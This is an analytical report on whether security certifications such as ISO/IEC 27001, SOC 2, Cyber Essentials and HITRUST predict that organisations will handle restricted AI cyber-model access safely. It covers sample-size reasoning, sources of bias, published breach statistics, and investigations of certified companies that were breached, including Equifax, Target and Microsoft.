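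Judging a certificate takes both halves of this information. In the example where the certificate is worthless, 80% of the safe customers are certified, and so are 80% of the customers that had a diversion. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the first makes the certificate look good and the second makes it look bad. In the table, certified applicants are safer, but most of the diversions (30 of 50) still happen at certified organisations because most applicants are certified. So neither a list of certified companies that went wrong nor a list of those that stayed out of trouble shows whether certificates work.

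### How many organisations a test would need

With only a few customers, luck could easily produce a gap like the one between 3.8% and 9.5%, or hide it. Researchers usually plan a study so that it has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists (80% power). Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

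n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the choice of 5% and 80%. Putting in the two risks gives about 294 organisations in each group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 297. So the study would need about 300 certified and 300 uncertified organisations, with roughly 11 diversions expected in the certified group and 29 in the uncertified group.

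Certified and uncertified applicants wouldn't apply in equal numbers, however. If 79% were certified, as in the example, an AI company that didn't balance the groups would need roughly 800 to 1,100 applicants in all, depending on the formula.

If half of Project Glasswing's 200 or so partners held a certificate, a study of all of them would have a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Many of the partners are large companies that are probably certified already, so there might be very few uncertified partners to compare them with. OpenAI's programme is bigger. In the spring the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Individuals don't hold ISO certificates, so a study could include only the teams, and there might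 or might not be enough of them.

The real rate of diversion isn't public and may be well below 5%. If it were 1%, with certificates spread as before, the study would need about 1,400 organisations in each group. A weaker link between certificates and diversion would also require a larger study, since Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the sample.

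A small study can also mislead by finding nothing. If 60 certified customers all get through a year without a diversion, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 5%, the same as the base rate in the example. Gan stresses that a result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the sample was too small.

### Why real data can mislead

Even with thousands of organisations, a simple comparison could give the wrong answer, and in either direction.

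**Large organisations are both certified and attacked more.** A big bank has customers who demand certificates, and it also has more money to steal, more staff to trick and more accounts to lose track of. Here is another invented example, in which certified organisations are safer at every size:

| | Certified | Diversions | Not certified | Diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
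| Small | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| All | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | 500 | 27 (5.4%) |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the bottom row alone that certificates are a bad sign, and this kind of mistake is common in security research. Moore (2024) writes in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* that direct comparisons often find more attacks on organisations that spend more on security, and that such findings can be spurious if researchers ignore when the money was spent or how attractive the target is. Woods and Böhme reach the same conclusion about both spending and installing updates in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They find that signs of good security do help explain who gets compromised once researchers account for threat and exposure.

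Correcting for size shows what a certificate adds to what an AI company already knows when it decides whether to admit an applicant. The company can see from the application form whether the applicant is a bank or a ten-person start-up, so it should compare certified banks with uncertified banks.

**Certified organisations may notice and report more.** Without good logs, an organisation may never find out that a contractor shared a login. Moore notes that many firms also prefer to hide attacks when the law lets them. If certified organisations are better at detecting incidents or more honest about them, they will look worse than they are. In *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, Sokol and Wang describe a finding that companies whose boards have a technology committee are more likely to have *reported* breaches. The committees may have helped companies find or disclose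 breaches, or companies with more trouble may have been the ones to set up committees. Data on reported breaches alone can't show which explanation is right.

**A certified company may fail in an area its audit didn't cover.** If somebody diverts access from Larkfield's AI workspace, a researcher would probably count that as a failure at a certified company, although the audit covered only the payroll product. Mixing such cases with organisations whose audits did cover the AI workspace would make a good audit look weaker than it is. But it would be just as wrong to excuse every failure as "out of scope" afterwards, because then no failure could count against a certificate, so researchers need to record each audit's scope before they know the outcome.

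**Certification status can change after an incident.** A certification body may withdraw a certificate after a serious incident, or the company may let it lapse. In the earlier example of a certificate with no predictive value, there were 40 diversions among 800 certified applicants and 10 among 200 others. Suppose 8 of those 40 organisations later lose their certificates, and a researcher then looks up who is certified today. The researcher will find 32 diversions among 792 certified organisations (4.0%) and 18 among 208 uncertified ones (8.7%), so the certificate appears to halve the risk. A company may also get certified after an incident to reassure its customers, which makes certificates look worse.

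**Nobody sees what rejected applicants would have done if admitted.** If an AI company admits uncertified applicants only when they are impressive in other ways, its uncertified customers will be unusually good, and certificates will seem to make little difference. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which studies judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

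### A study an AI company could run

An AI company could avoid most of these problems with little effort, because it controls the application form and can observe some of what applicants do afterwards. Anthropic's Defense Access tier would be a good place to start, because applicants don't need a certificate and having one should have little effect on whether they are accepted.

The company would add questions to the form about which certificates the organisation holds, when they expire, and whether the audit covered the systems where people will use the model. It should ask every applicant and store the answers with the date. It would also record each organisation's size, industry and number of users. In the Red Team tier, it should ask applicants about all the proofs they hold, because an applicant that sends in its annual report may also have an ISO certificate, and counting it as uncertified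 would make the comparison less accurate.

Next, the company would define diversion, misuse and unsafe operation in writing and count cases of each separately. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that security policy leans too heavily on proxy measures and should treat harm as the main outcome. Here that means counting logins that reached unapproved people, not late access reviews. Staff investigating a suspected case shouldn't know whether the customer is certified.

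The company would then follow every admitted organisation for the same length of time, say twelve months, including those whose access it cuts off early. It shouldn't rely on customers to report their own problems. Anthropic already requires most organisations in its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, although some are exempt. The company could check random samples of certified and uncertified customers' accounts with equal care, which would remove much of the difference in how likely it is to detect problems in each group.

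Finally, it would publish at least the number of certified organisations with and without a diversion, and the same two numbers for uncertified organisations. Ideally, it would separate these counts by large and small organisations, and by whether the audit covered the AI systems. None of this requires naming a customer. It should also give the range of differences consistent with the data. If 11 of 300 certified organisations and 29 of 300 uncertified ones suffered a diversion, the gap would be 6 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10.

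If one company has too few customers, several could pool their counts, as Hickey and colleagues suggest for research on rare diseases. They also suggest combining outcomes to get more events, but that would be riskier here. A certificate may well predict diversion better than misuse, and a combined count could hide whatever predictive value it has.

Such a study would show only whether certificates predict safe use. To find out whether certification makes organisations safer, an AI company could offer to pay for audits at a randomly chosen half of its uncertified customers and compare the two halves a year or two later. That would cost far more than adding questions to a form, and the company doesn't need to know this to decide which customers to admit.

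## Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

British ministers often repeat that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The American scheme HITRUST reports that fewer than 1 in 100 of the environments it certifies suffer a breach each year. Both figures may reflect a real difference, but weaknesses in both probably make the certificates look more effective than they are. Neither figure covers ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, the two that Anthropic accepts, and there is much less evidence on those. The most careful study of whether security measures reduce attacks looked at Israeli firms and did not examine certificates.

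### Where the 92% comes from

In October 2024 Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, told an event for the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). She cited the 92% figure as evidence.

Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate, so the government did not calculate it itself. Anne W heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency behind the scheme. The insurer AIG UK underwrites the policy and the broker Sutcliffe & Co administers it, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that runs Cyber Essentials for the NCSC. The figure therefore probably comes from the claims records of the insurer or the broker, neither of which is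 a neutral researcher.

Only organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get the policy. The certificate must cover the whole organisation, and the policy pays out at most £25,000. The turnover of a software company with 300 employees, like the imaginary Larkfield, would probably be too high to qualify. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the banks, power companies and large technology firms that might want a restricted AI model.

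Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the British government, explains that an earlier version of the figure, 80%, compared 2022 claims by organisations that had a certificate with claims by organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. If the 92% figure makes the same kind of comparison, it has two strengths. Every organisation has the same cover, so the same events count as a claim, and a claim is a sign that something actually went wrong.

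The policy comes free with certification, so organisations that have the same policy without a certificate presumably paid for it. Organisations that pay for cyber insurance often have some reason to think they will need it, whereas certificate holders only have to opt in. Some holders also told Pye Tait that they already had larger policies elsewhere. After a serious attack, they might claim on the larger policy, and the provider of the free one would have no record of a claim. Both problems would make certificate holders look safer than they are.

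There may be some bias in the other direction. Almost two thirds of the certificate holders in Pye Tait's survey agreed that the scheme helps them recognise a common attack, so they may claim for attacks that uncertified organisations would not notice. This probably matters less, because an attack that costs enough to justify a claim is hard to miss.

The figure has also risen a lot. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* put the reduction in claims at 60% for small and medium-sized businesses. It was 80% in the 2023 review and 92% by September 2024, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). Certificates are unlikely to have become so much more protective in two years, especially as Anne W writes that the basic set of controls has not changed since 2014. There may be so few claims that a handful can shift the percentage, or the provider may have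 changed its method. Outsiders can't tell, because Clark, Anne W and IASME's announcement all give the percentage without the number of claims.

Taken at face value, the 92% figure would make the certificate a very strong sign of lower risk. Just over 31,000 British organisations had one in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. When holders are this rare, a 92% lower risk means a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, which is below the 0.1 that Deeks and Altman count as strong evidence. If the problems above account for half of the reduction, the risk would be 46% lower and the ratio about 0.54, which is still more useful than the 0.75 in the previous section's invented example.

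The government can't check the 92% insurance figure against its own records. In December 2025 a parliamentary question asked how many organisations had reported cyber incidents in the past year, and how many of those had adopted Cyber Essentials beforehand. Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but doesn't hold data on whether they reported an incident. Narayan then cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence. There were 54,678 live certificates by then, which would be enough for a proper comparison if someone matched them against the breach reports that regulators receive.

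### What the official evaluation measured

Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former holders of a Cyber Essentials certificate and 516 organisations that had never had one. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders and wrote three case studies. The sample is decent, but the survey was mostly about beliefs. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protect them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected.

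Organisations that had never been through the scheme were about as confident in their own security as certificate holders. Pye Tait suspects that many of these uncertified organisations are overconfident, and some certificate holders said that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. This counts in the scheme's favour, but it also means that an organisation's confidence is a poor guide to its security.

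Clark said in the minister's speech that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait's evaluation, published the same day, gives this claim little support. Of the 315 organisations asked, only 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires the firms in its network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, and IASME quotes it as seeing around 80% fewer incidents. But that is the company's own account, there is no similar network to compare it with, and a company that imposes such a rule is likely to tighten other security measures at the same time.

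In the evaluation, 35% of holders said their main reason for getting certified was that a government contract required it. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the same controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, much of the difference in insurance claims comes from the kind of organisation that applies. The certificate could still help an AI company predict risk.

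Pye Tait also cites 2015 research by Such and colleagues, which found that the five controls mitigated 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities and that none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls protect against common vulnerabilities when applied properly. But the research measured vulnerabilities rather than breaches, and it doesn't show how many certificate holders keep the controls working all year. The scheme also isn't designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks, which an organisation with a powerful hacking model might well attract.

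### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST, which issues its own certificates, publishes the share of its certified environments that avoided a breach each year. The rate was 99.36% in 2022 and 2023 and 99.41% in 2024, according to an infographic from HITRUST (2026). A recent press release from HITRUST (2026) gives a rate of 99.62%, which means about 1 environment in 260 had a breach. HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) describes the scheme as the only one of its kind with "statistically proven outcomes".

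The infographic compares these rates with a 2024 survey by the insurer Munich Re, in which more than 40% of organisations said they had had a breach. This comparison, which implies that HITRUST's customers were nearly 70 times safer in 2024 than everyone else, is unfair for several reasons.

HITRUST's figure counts *environments*, meaning the particular systems that an assessment covers, while Munich Re's counts whole organisations. If a hospital group runs ten systems, has a HITRUST certificate for two of them, and an attacker breaks into one of the other eight, the group belongs among the 40% but its certified environments still count as breach-free. A hospital group is bound to have more breaches than two of its systems, even if the certificate does nothing.

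Survey figures also depend heavily on what counts as a breach. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which Ipsos runs for the British government, found that 82% of medium-sized and large businesses had experienced a cyber incident in the past year. Most of those incidents were phishing emails. Only 22% of the affected businesses, or about 18% of all the businesses, reported an outcome such as losing access to files or having a website slowed down. A certifier could use either figure in a comparison, depending on which made the contrast more impressive.

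HITRUST's 0.59% incident rate for 2024 also seems to rely on its customers' own reports, since HITRUST (2025) says that certified organisations "reported" it. All breach surveys have a similar weakness. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, another British government study, covers only breaches that organisations could identify and were willing to report. But HITRUST's customers may have more reason to stay silent than businesses answering a government questionnaire, because they are reporting a failure to the body that certified them and could lose their certificate.

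HITRUST could produce much better evidence from data it probably already has. It certifies at several levels, some much more demanding than others, and could publish breach rates by level and organisation size. If environments at the strictest level had fewer breaches than similar ones at the easiest, that would suggest that thorough assessment is associated with safety. HITRUST could also track organisations that began an assessment but never finished it.

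The low rate is still useful as an absolute number. If it is right, an AI company with 200 customers who all use its model inside their certified environments could expect about one breach a year among those environments. But the rate alone doesn't show how much worse 200 similar uncertified customers would do.

### Direct evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

A PECB article is titled *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. PECB trains auditors, so it has an interest in the answer. More importantly, the claim would be weak evidence that certification prevents breaches even if it were true. If 10% of large companies had been certified at the time and certification made no difference to their security, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten largest breaches involved a certified company.

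A thesis by Pandey comes closer to a direct test by comparing certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identified three areas of the standard as the most important for preventing breaches: access control, operations security and relations with suppliers. This could help a company decide where to spend money, but every organisation in the sample had been breached, so the thesis can't show whether certified organisations have fewer breaches than others.

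Studies of how share prices react to certification do not measure security, and their results conflict. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports a rise in share prices after 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification, while *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) reports a fall.

None of the studies in this section compares breaches at companies with and without a SOC 2 report. Such a study would be harder to do than one on ISO/IEC 27001 because there is no official public register of SOC 2 reports, and companies generally share them only with customers who ask. A researcher would have to find out which companies had a report on the date of each breach, and announcements on company websites often omit both the period and the scope. The AI companies and large buyers that collect these reports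 are much better placed to do such a study.

### Do the controls behind a certificate reduce attacks?

Certificates are supposed to work by getting organisations to adopt security controls, so it matters whether those controls reduce attacks. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, studied this using a survey that Israel's statistics bureau and cyber directorate ran in 2020 and 2021. Firms were legally required to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 that received the questionnaire did. The survey covered private businesses with more than ten employees, except those in agriculture, finance, education and health. Firms reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

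In a simple comparison that allowed for a firm's size, industry and internet use, each extra security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of having handled an attack. The likely reasons are the two that Moore warns about: when firms spend on security and how attractive they are as targets.

Gandal and colleagues tried to get around this with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how many security measures a firm has but has no other connection with whether attackers hit it. If firms that differ only in this respect also differ in how often they handle attacks, the measures must be the reason. The researchers used a survey question about whether firms had implemented guidance that the cyber directorate issued in June 2017, about two years before the period the survey covered. They restricted the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the guidance.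 Of these, 384 said they had fully implemented it, and the other 609 had done so partly or not at all.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Firms that fully implemented the guidance had about 1.24 more security measures than otherwise similar firms.
2. They were also about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled an attack.
3. If the extra measures explain the whole gap, each one reduces the chance of an attack by 5.8 / 1.24 ≈ 4.7 points.

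For a large firm with high revenue that sells online and uses cloud services, this implies that having 18 of the 20 measures instead of 13 cuts the yearly chance of handling an attack from 81% to 58%. The researchers ran the same analysis on six basic measures: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software still supported by its manufacturer, and encryption. Having all six cut the chance from 80% to 42%.

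These effects are large but less certain than they look. Both results come from the same 5.8-point gap, so they don't independently confirm each other. Firms that implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic measures, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives the 38-point reduction. This calculation attributes the whole gap to the six basic measures, but the same firms probably had more of the other 14 measures too, so 38 points is probably too high.

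The estimates are also imprecise. The effect of one extra measure could plausibly be anything from a 10-point reduction to an increase of almost 1 point. The p-value is 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the result is significant in a one-sided test.

A bigger worry is that the instrument may be invalid. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they assume that vigilance prevents attacks only by leading the firm to adopt more measures. But a vigilant firm probably also carries out each measure better. It might check its malware alerts every morning, while another firm that reports the same measure never opens them. The method would attribute any resulting difference in attacks to the number of measures. The researchers expect a different flaw to make their estimate too low, since some firms may have implemented the guidance because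 they had been attacked.

The survey also counted unsuccessful attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack said it did any harm. A firm with good monitoring may detect more attempts than a careless firm, so the study can't show whether the measures prevent serious breaches.

The Israeli data also allows a rough prediction of the kind an AI company needs. Among firms that said they had fully implemented the guidance, 42% had handled an attack, compared with 49% of the others. A yes answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, which is weak evidence. The firms were also reporting on themselves, as applicants do when Anthropic asks them to attest to their safeguards. The Israeli firms gained nothing by exaggerating, but an applicant could gain access to a powerful model, so its answer may be even weaker evidence.

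Research on American hospitals, summarised by Gandal and colleagues, shows that the timing of security investment matters. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated hospitals that invested before any breach from those that invested afterwards. Using a proportional hazards model, which compares how soon breaches happen in different groups, they found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a later breach. An AI company could similarly ask when an applicant first got its certificate and whether it had a breach shortly before. This would help distinguish a firm that has held a certificate for years without a breach from one that rushed through an audit after losing its customers' data.

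The British longitudinal survey, which interviews many of the same organisations each year, confirms that incidents push organisations to act. Among those that reported an incident with some real effect in their first interview, 2.5 gained the full set of five Cyber Essentials controls for every one that lost it, compared with 1.1 among those with no incident. But incidents made no significant difference to whether organisations took up a recognised standard (Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO/IEC 27001). Organisations seem to improve their security after an incident without necessarily getting certified. If so, this distortion may affect certificates less than lists of controls, though the survey asked organisations whether they "adhere" to a standard, not whether they hold a certificate.

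In the same survey, past incidents predicted later ones better than anything above. Of the organisations that had an incident with a real effect before their first interview, 57% reported another at the second, while only 16% of those with no earlier incident reported one. These figures exclude phishing emails. Some of the difference is because large organisations attract more attacks, but the repeat rate was 55% for medium-sized businesses alone. An AI company might learn more from applicants' past incidents than from their certificates, if applicants disclosed them honestly.

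### From controls to certificates

Controls reduce attacks, and auditors check controls. To conclude from these findings that certificate holders have fewer attacks, we must also assume that they actually have the controls that matter, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

Pye Tait's survey included 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 55%. These controls are very basic, and some also appear on the Israeli list of six. The organisations may have had good reasons for leaving some out, as ISO/IEC 27001 allows, but an AI company that takes the certificate as proof of prompt updates and two-factor login will often be wrong. Toftegaard (2022) examined whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification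 had improved the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators and found mixed results.

The Israeli study has the best method here, but because of this gap it can't rank first as evidence about certificates. The table ranks the evidence by how well it shows that holders of a particular certificate have fewer breaches than similar organisations without one.

| Evidence, strongest first | Certificate | What the researchers or certifiers counted | Strength |
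|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 60% to 92% fewer | Cyber Essentials, at small British organisations | Claims on a policy worth up to £25,000 | Moderate: compares holders with non-holders, but the two groups may differ in other ways |
| Yearly breach rates from HITRUST | HITRUST | Breaches in certified environments | Weak: no comparable uncertified group |
| Survey by Pye Tait Consulting | Cyber Essentials | Mostly opinions | Weak: organisations without a certificate were as confident |
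| Breach samples from Pandey and PECB | ISO/IEC 27001 | Major breaches only | Very weak: no count of organisations that avoided a breach |
| Surveys and hospital studies from Gandal and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson | None | Attacks or breaches, by security measures or spending | Good evidence on controls, indirect on any certificate |

The table omits SOC 2 because none of these studies covers it. The best evidence is for the cheapest and simplest certificate, which Anthropic's published list of accepted proofs doesn't include.

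## Why were certified companies breached?

Investigations of large breaches can show what goes wrong inside a certified company, which breach rates don't. Six of these investigations concern companies that had a certificate at the time: Heartland Payment Systems (2008), Target (2013), Equifax (2017), Microsoft (2023), PowerSchool (2024) and Coupang (2025). The evidence that PowerSchool had a certificate is weaker than for the others.

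Cases like these can show how certified companies fail but not how often, because nobody writes official reports on certified companies that weren't breached. According to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, 27 of the 263 companies with ISMS-P, South Korea's state-run certificate for security and privacy management, had suffered a breach by December 2025. That is about one in ten, but the figure means little without a matching count for uncertified companies.

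### Controls that worked only on paper

Equifax, an American credit bureau, had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when attackers took the personal data of more than 143 million people in 2017. EY CertifyPoint, part of the accounting firm EY, issued the certificate, which covered Equifax's sites in more than 13 countries. Equifax had held such certificates since at least 2011. These details come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law.

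On 8 March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, the software that ran a website where Americans could dispute errors in their credit files. The security team sent an alert telling staff to install the fix, but nobody installed it on that website, and the tool that should have detected this searched the wrong folder. Attackers used the flaw to get in on 13 May.

Two more safeguards then failed. The firewalls between the website and Equifax's databases allowed such a wide range of requests that the attackers could copy data from hundreds of tables. The Commissioner called the firewalls "glass walls". Equifax had also let an internal security certificate (a file used for encrypted connections, unrelated to ISO) expire, which hid the suspicious traffic. Staff spotted the attack when they renewed the certificate on 29 July, about 77 days after the attack began.

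All three failures were in areas that ISO/IEC 27001 covers. EY CertifyPoint had certified the quality of Equifax's processes for updating software and detecting hackers, according to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a summary of a MarketWatch report. Under Equifax's process, staff were supposed to install the fix within 48 hours.

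The auditors visited only a sample of sites. Since at least 2014, the sample had not included the Toronto headquarters, where most of the Canadian subsidiary's security staff worked. Other firms that Equifax hired easily found serious problems. A penetration test in December 2015 concluded that Equifax's external network did not meet its security objectives, and a year later the testers found some of the same problems. In July 2017, when the attackers were already inside, Equifax had still only partly fixed some of the high-risk problems.

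Equifax Canada argued, in effect, that its parent's certificate was enough assurance. The Commissioner answered that relying on another organisation's certificate is generally reasonable if a suitable body issued it, it uses a suitable standard, and nothing else points to security problems. Equifax Canada met the first two conditions but not the third, because it had seen the penetration tests. An AI company that receives only a certificate has no way to check the third condition.

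Coupang's certificate raises similar doubts. The South Korean online retailer obtained ISMS-P in 2024, and in 2025 a former employee accessed the personal data of more than 33 million customers. According to Digital Today, the attacker was a developer who had worked on Coupang's login system and had taken a *signing key*, the secret a company uses to mark login passes as genuine. Anyone with the key can forge a pass for any customer without knowing a password. The developer left in November 2024 and Coupang failed to cancel the key immediately, according to teiss' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack*. The developer tested forged passes in January 2025 and began copying data on a large scale in April, but Coupang didn't notice until November.

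The Korea Times (2026) reported that investigators had also found signing keys stored on laptops, and quoted an official who called the breach "a clear management failure". Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach* (2026) reported that the privacy regulator imposed the fine in June 2026 and that its chairperson blamed inadequate basic safety management. ISMS-P has requirements on encryption keys and the access of people who leave, so Coupang should have had rules on both. In December 2025 the government planned to check whether Coupang's practices matched the management system it had described when applying for certification.

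A routine audit could easily miss a failure like this. The usual check on former employees might have found all their accounts at Coupang closed, but the attacker didn't need one. The imaginary Larkfield's shared API key had the same weakness on a smaller scale, and Anthropic's seven-day rule is meant to limit that weakness. If Coupang had replaced its signing keys every seven days, the stolen one would have stopped working weeks before the developer's first test.

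### Systems and rules that the audit left out

Microsoft's 2023 breach also began with an old signing key. In May and June that year, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and 503 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The most thorough account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the government.

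Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes, and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for business accounts automatically but still changed the consumer ones by hand. After that manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys, and it had no alarm to warn staff about aging keys. The hackers obtained the 2016 key, but Microsoft still couldn't tell the Board how or when.

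The stolen consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, didn't properly check which kind of key had signed a pass, so the key worked on almost any account there. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using an alert its own staff had written and detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers on a more expensive plan.

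FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's government cloud at its moderate level in November 2014, according to FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, and Microsoft stated that the approval extended to government plans for Exchange Online. It is less clear whether the approval covered what failed. The consumer login system was a separate product with its own keys, so the assessors probably had no reason to examine the 2016 key. The faulty check was in Exchange Online, and the assessors did cover at least the government version. Some victims, such as the British organisations, would not have been using that version.

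A wider scope might not have helped much, because the Board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently demand good practice in managing keys or issuing login passes. Assessors can check every requirement and still miss a danger that the requirements leave out. The Board recommended regular re-evaluation of older FedRAMP approvals and special reviews after especially serious events. It also blamed Microsoft's culture for giving security too little priority, which is hard for an assessor to test. FedRAMP still lists the service as certified, with the original date of 20 November 2014.

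Equifax left a database out of its yearly PCI DSS certification that held the card details of some Canadians who had paid it by phone for fraud alerts or credit reports. A company may legitimately narrow the scope of a SOC 2 report, but the payment industry's rules require PCI DSS certification to cover every system an organisation uses to handle card data, so the omission broke those rules. An outsider who heard that Equifax was PCI DSS certified would not have known about it.

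### Entry through another company

Target, an American retail chain, passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, its finance chief John Mulligan told the Senate (reported by Digital Transactions). In November and December, thieves stole 40 million customers' card numbers and personal information on up to 110 million people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They first got in using login details stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor that had access to part of Target's network.

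The contractor's weak security doesn't explain how the thieves reached the cash registers. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon, which investigates card breaches, to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, which showed that an intruder inside the network could reach and take complete control of every cash register in every store.

The registers handled card data, so they were plainly within the audit. PCI DSS doesn't require a retailer to separate its card systems from the rest of its network, but without that separation the whole network falls within the assessment. So either Target's assessors accepted a separation that didn't work, or they should have examined the systems the contractor could reach as carefully as the registers. Mulligan gave no details of the audit, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

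PowerSchool was itself the supplier, making software that schools across North America use to store pupils' records. Its support staff could access those records through an online portal. In December 2024 an intruder with a stolen login used the portal to take data from many schools at once, and a school's records could be stolen this way even if its own network was secure.

After the breach, PowerSchool made staff reach the portal through its private network, which requires a second login step, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025). Before that, the stolen login alone had evidently been enough. Regulators in Alberta and Ontario examined the support accounts' permissions as well as multi-factor login. The *Investigation Report Regarding PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner, has a separate section on the remote support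 permissions, which determined how many schools' records one stolen login could open.

PowerSchool's certification is the least certain of the six. After the breach, the company told customers that it was "continuing" its outside audits, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which implies that they had begun earlier. The statement doesn't give their dates or scope. Any serious audit of a company that stores children's records should cover the portal, but the statement doesn't show whether these did.

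### Did Heartland lapse, or did its assessors miss something?

Heartland, then the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, had passed its PCI DSS assessment five years in a row, most recently in April 2008. Hackers entered its payment system in May. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) includes Heartland's statement that nothing significant had changed between the assessment and the breach.

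The payment industry suspected a lapse, in which a company meets the standard when assessed and then lets its security slip, but one month is little time for that. US prosecutors later alleged that the hackers had first broken into Heartland's corporate network in December 2007, by typing database commands into a page on its website. If so, they had been in that network for about four months when the assessors approved the company. The assessment certainly covered the payment system, but it may not have covered the website, because PCI DSS concentrates on systems that handle card data and those connected to them.

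Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. By 12 March, Visa had removed it from the list of compliant processors and would let it return only after a new assessment, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Anyone who checked the list that spring would have counted Heartland as a breach at an uncertified company. Equifax similarly disclosed in 2017 that it had lost some of its ISO certifications for a time, as reported in American Banker's *Equifax says it may lose access to some card data over breach*. A study that used certification status from after a breach would make certificates look protective, because at least two of the six companies lost certifications after they were breached.

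### The six breaches compared

| Company | Certificate | What failed | Inside the audit's scope? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2008 | PCI DSS, passed April 2008 | Hackers moved from the corporate network into the payment system | Payment system yes, website unclear | Disputed: a lapse, or missed by the assessors |
| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS, passed September 2013 | A contractor's stolen login; nothing to keep intruders away from the cash registers | Registers yes | Entry through a supplier, then a control that didn't work |
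| Equifax, 2017 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Missed software fix, firewalls too open, late detection | Yes, though auditors only sampled sites | On paper but not working |
| Microsoft, 2023 | FedRAMP moderate, since 2014 | Old key never retired; email service accepted the wrong kind of key | Key probably not; email service yes, in the government version | Partly outside scope, and partly a gap in the rules |
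| PowerSchool, 2024 | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, by its own account | A stolen login was enough to open the support portal | Unknown | For the schools, entry through a supplier; otherwise unclear |
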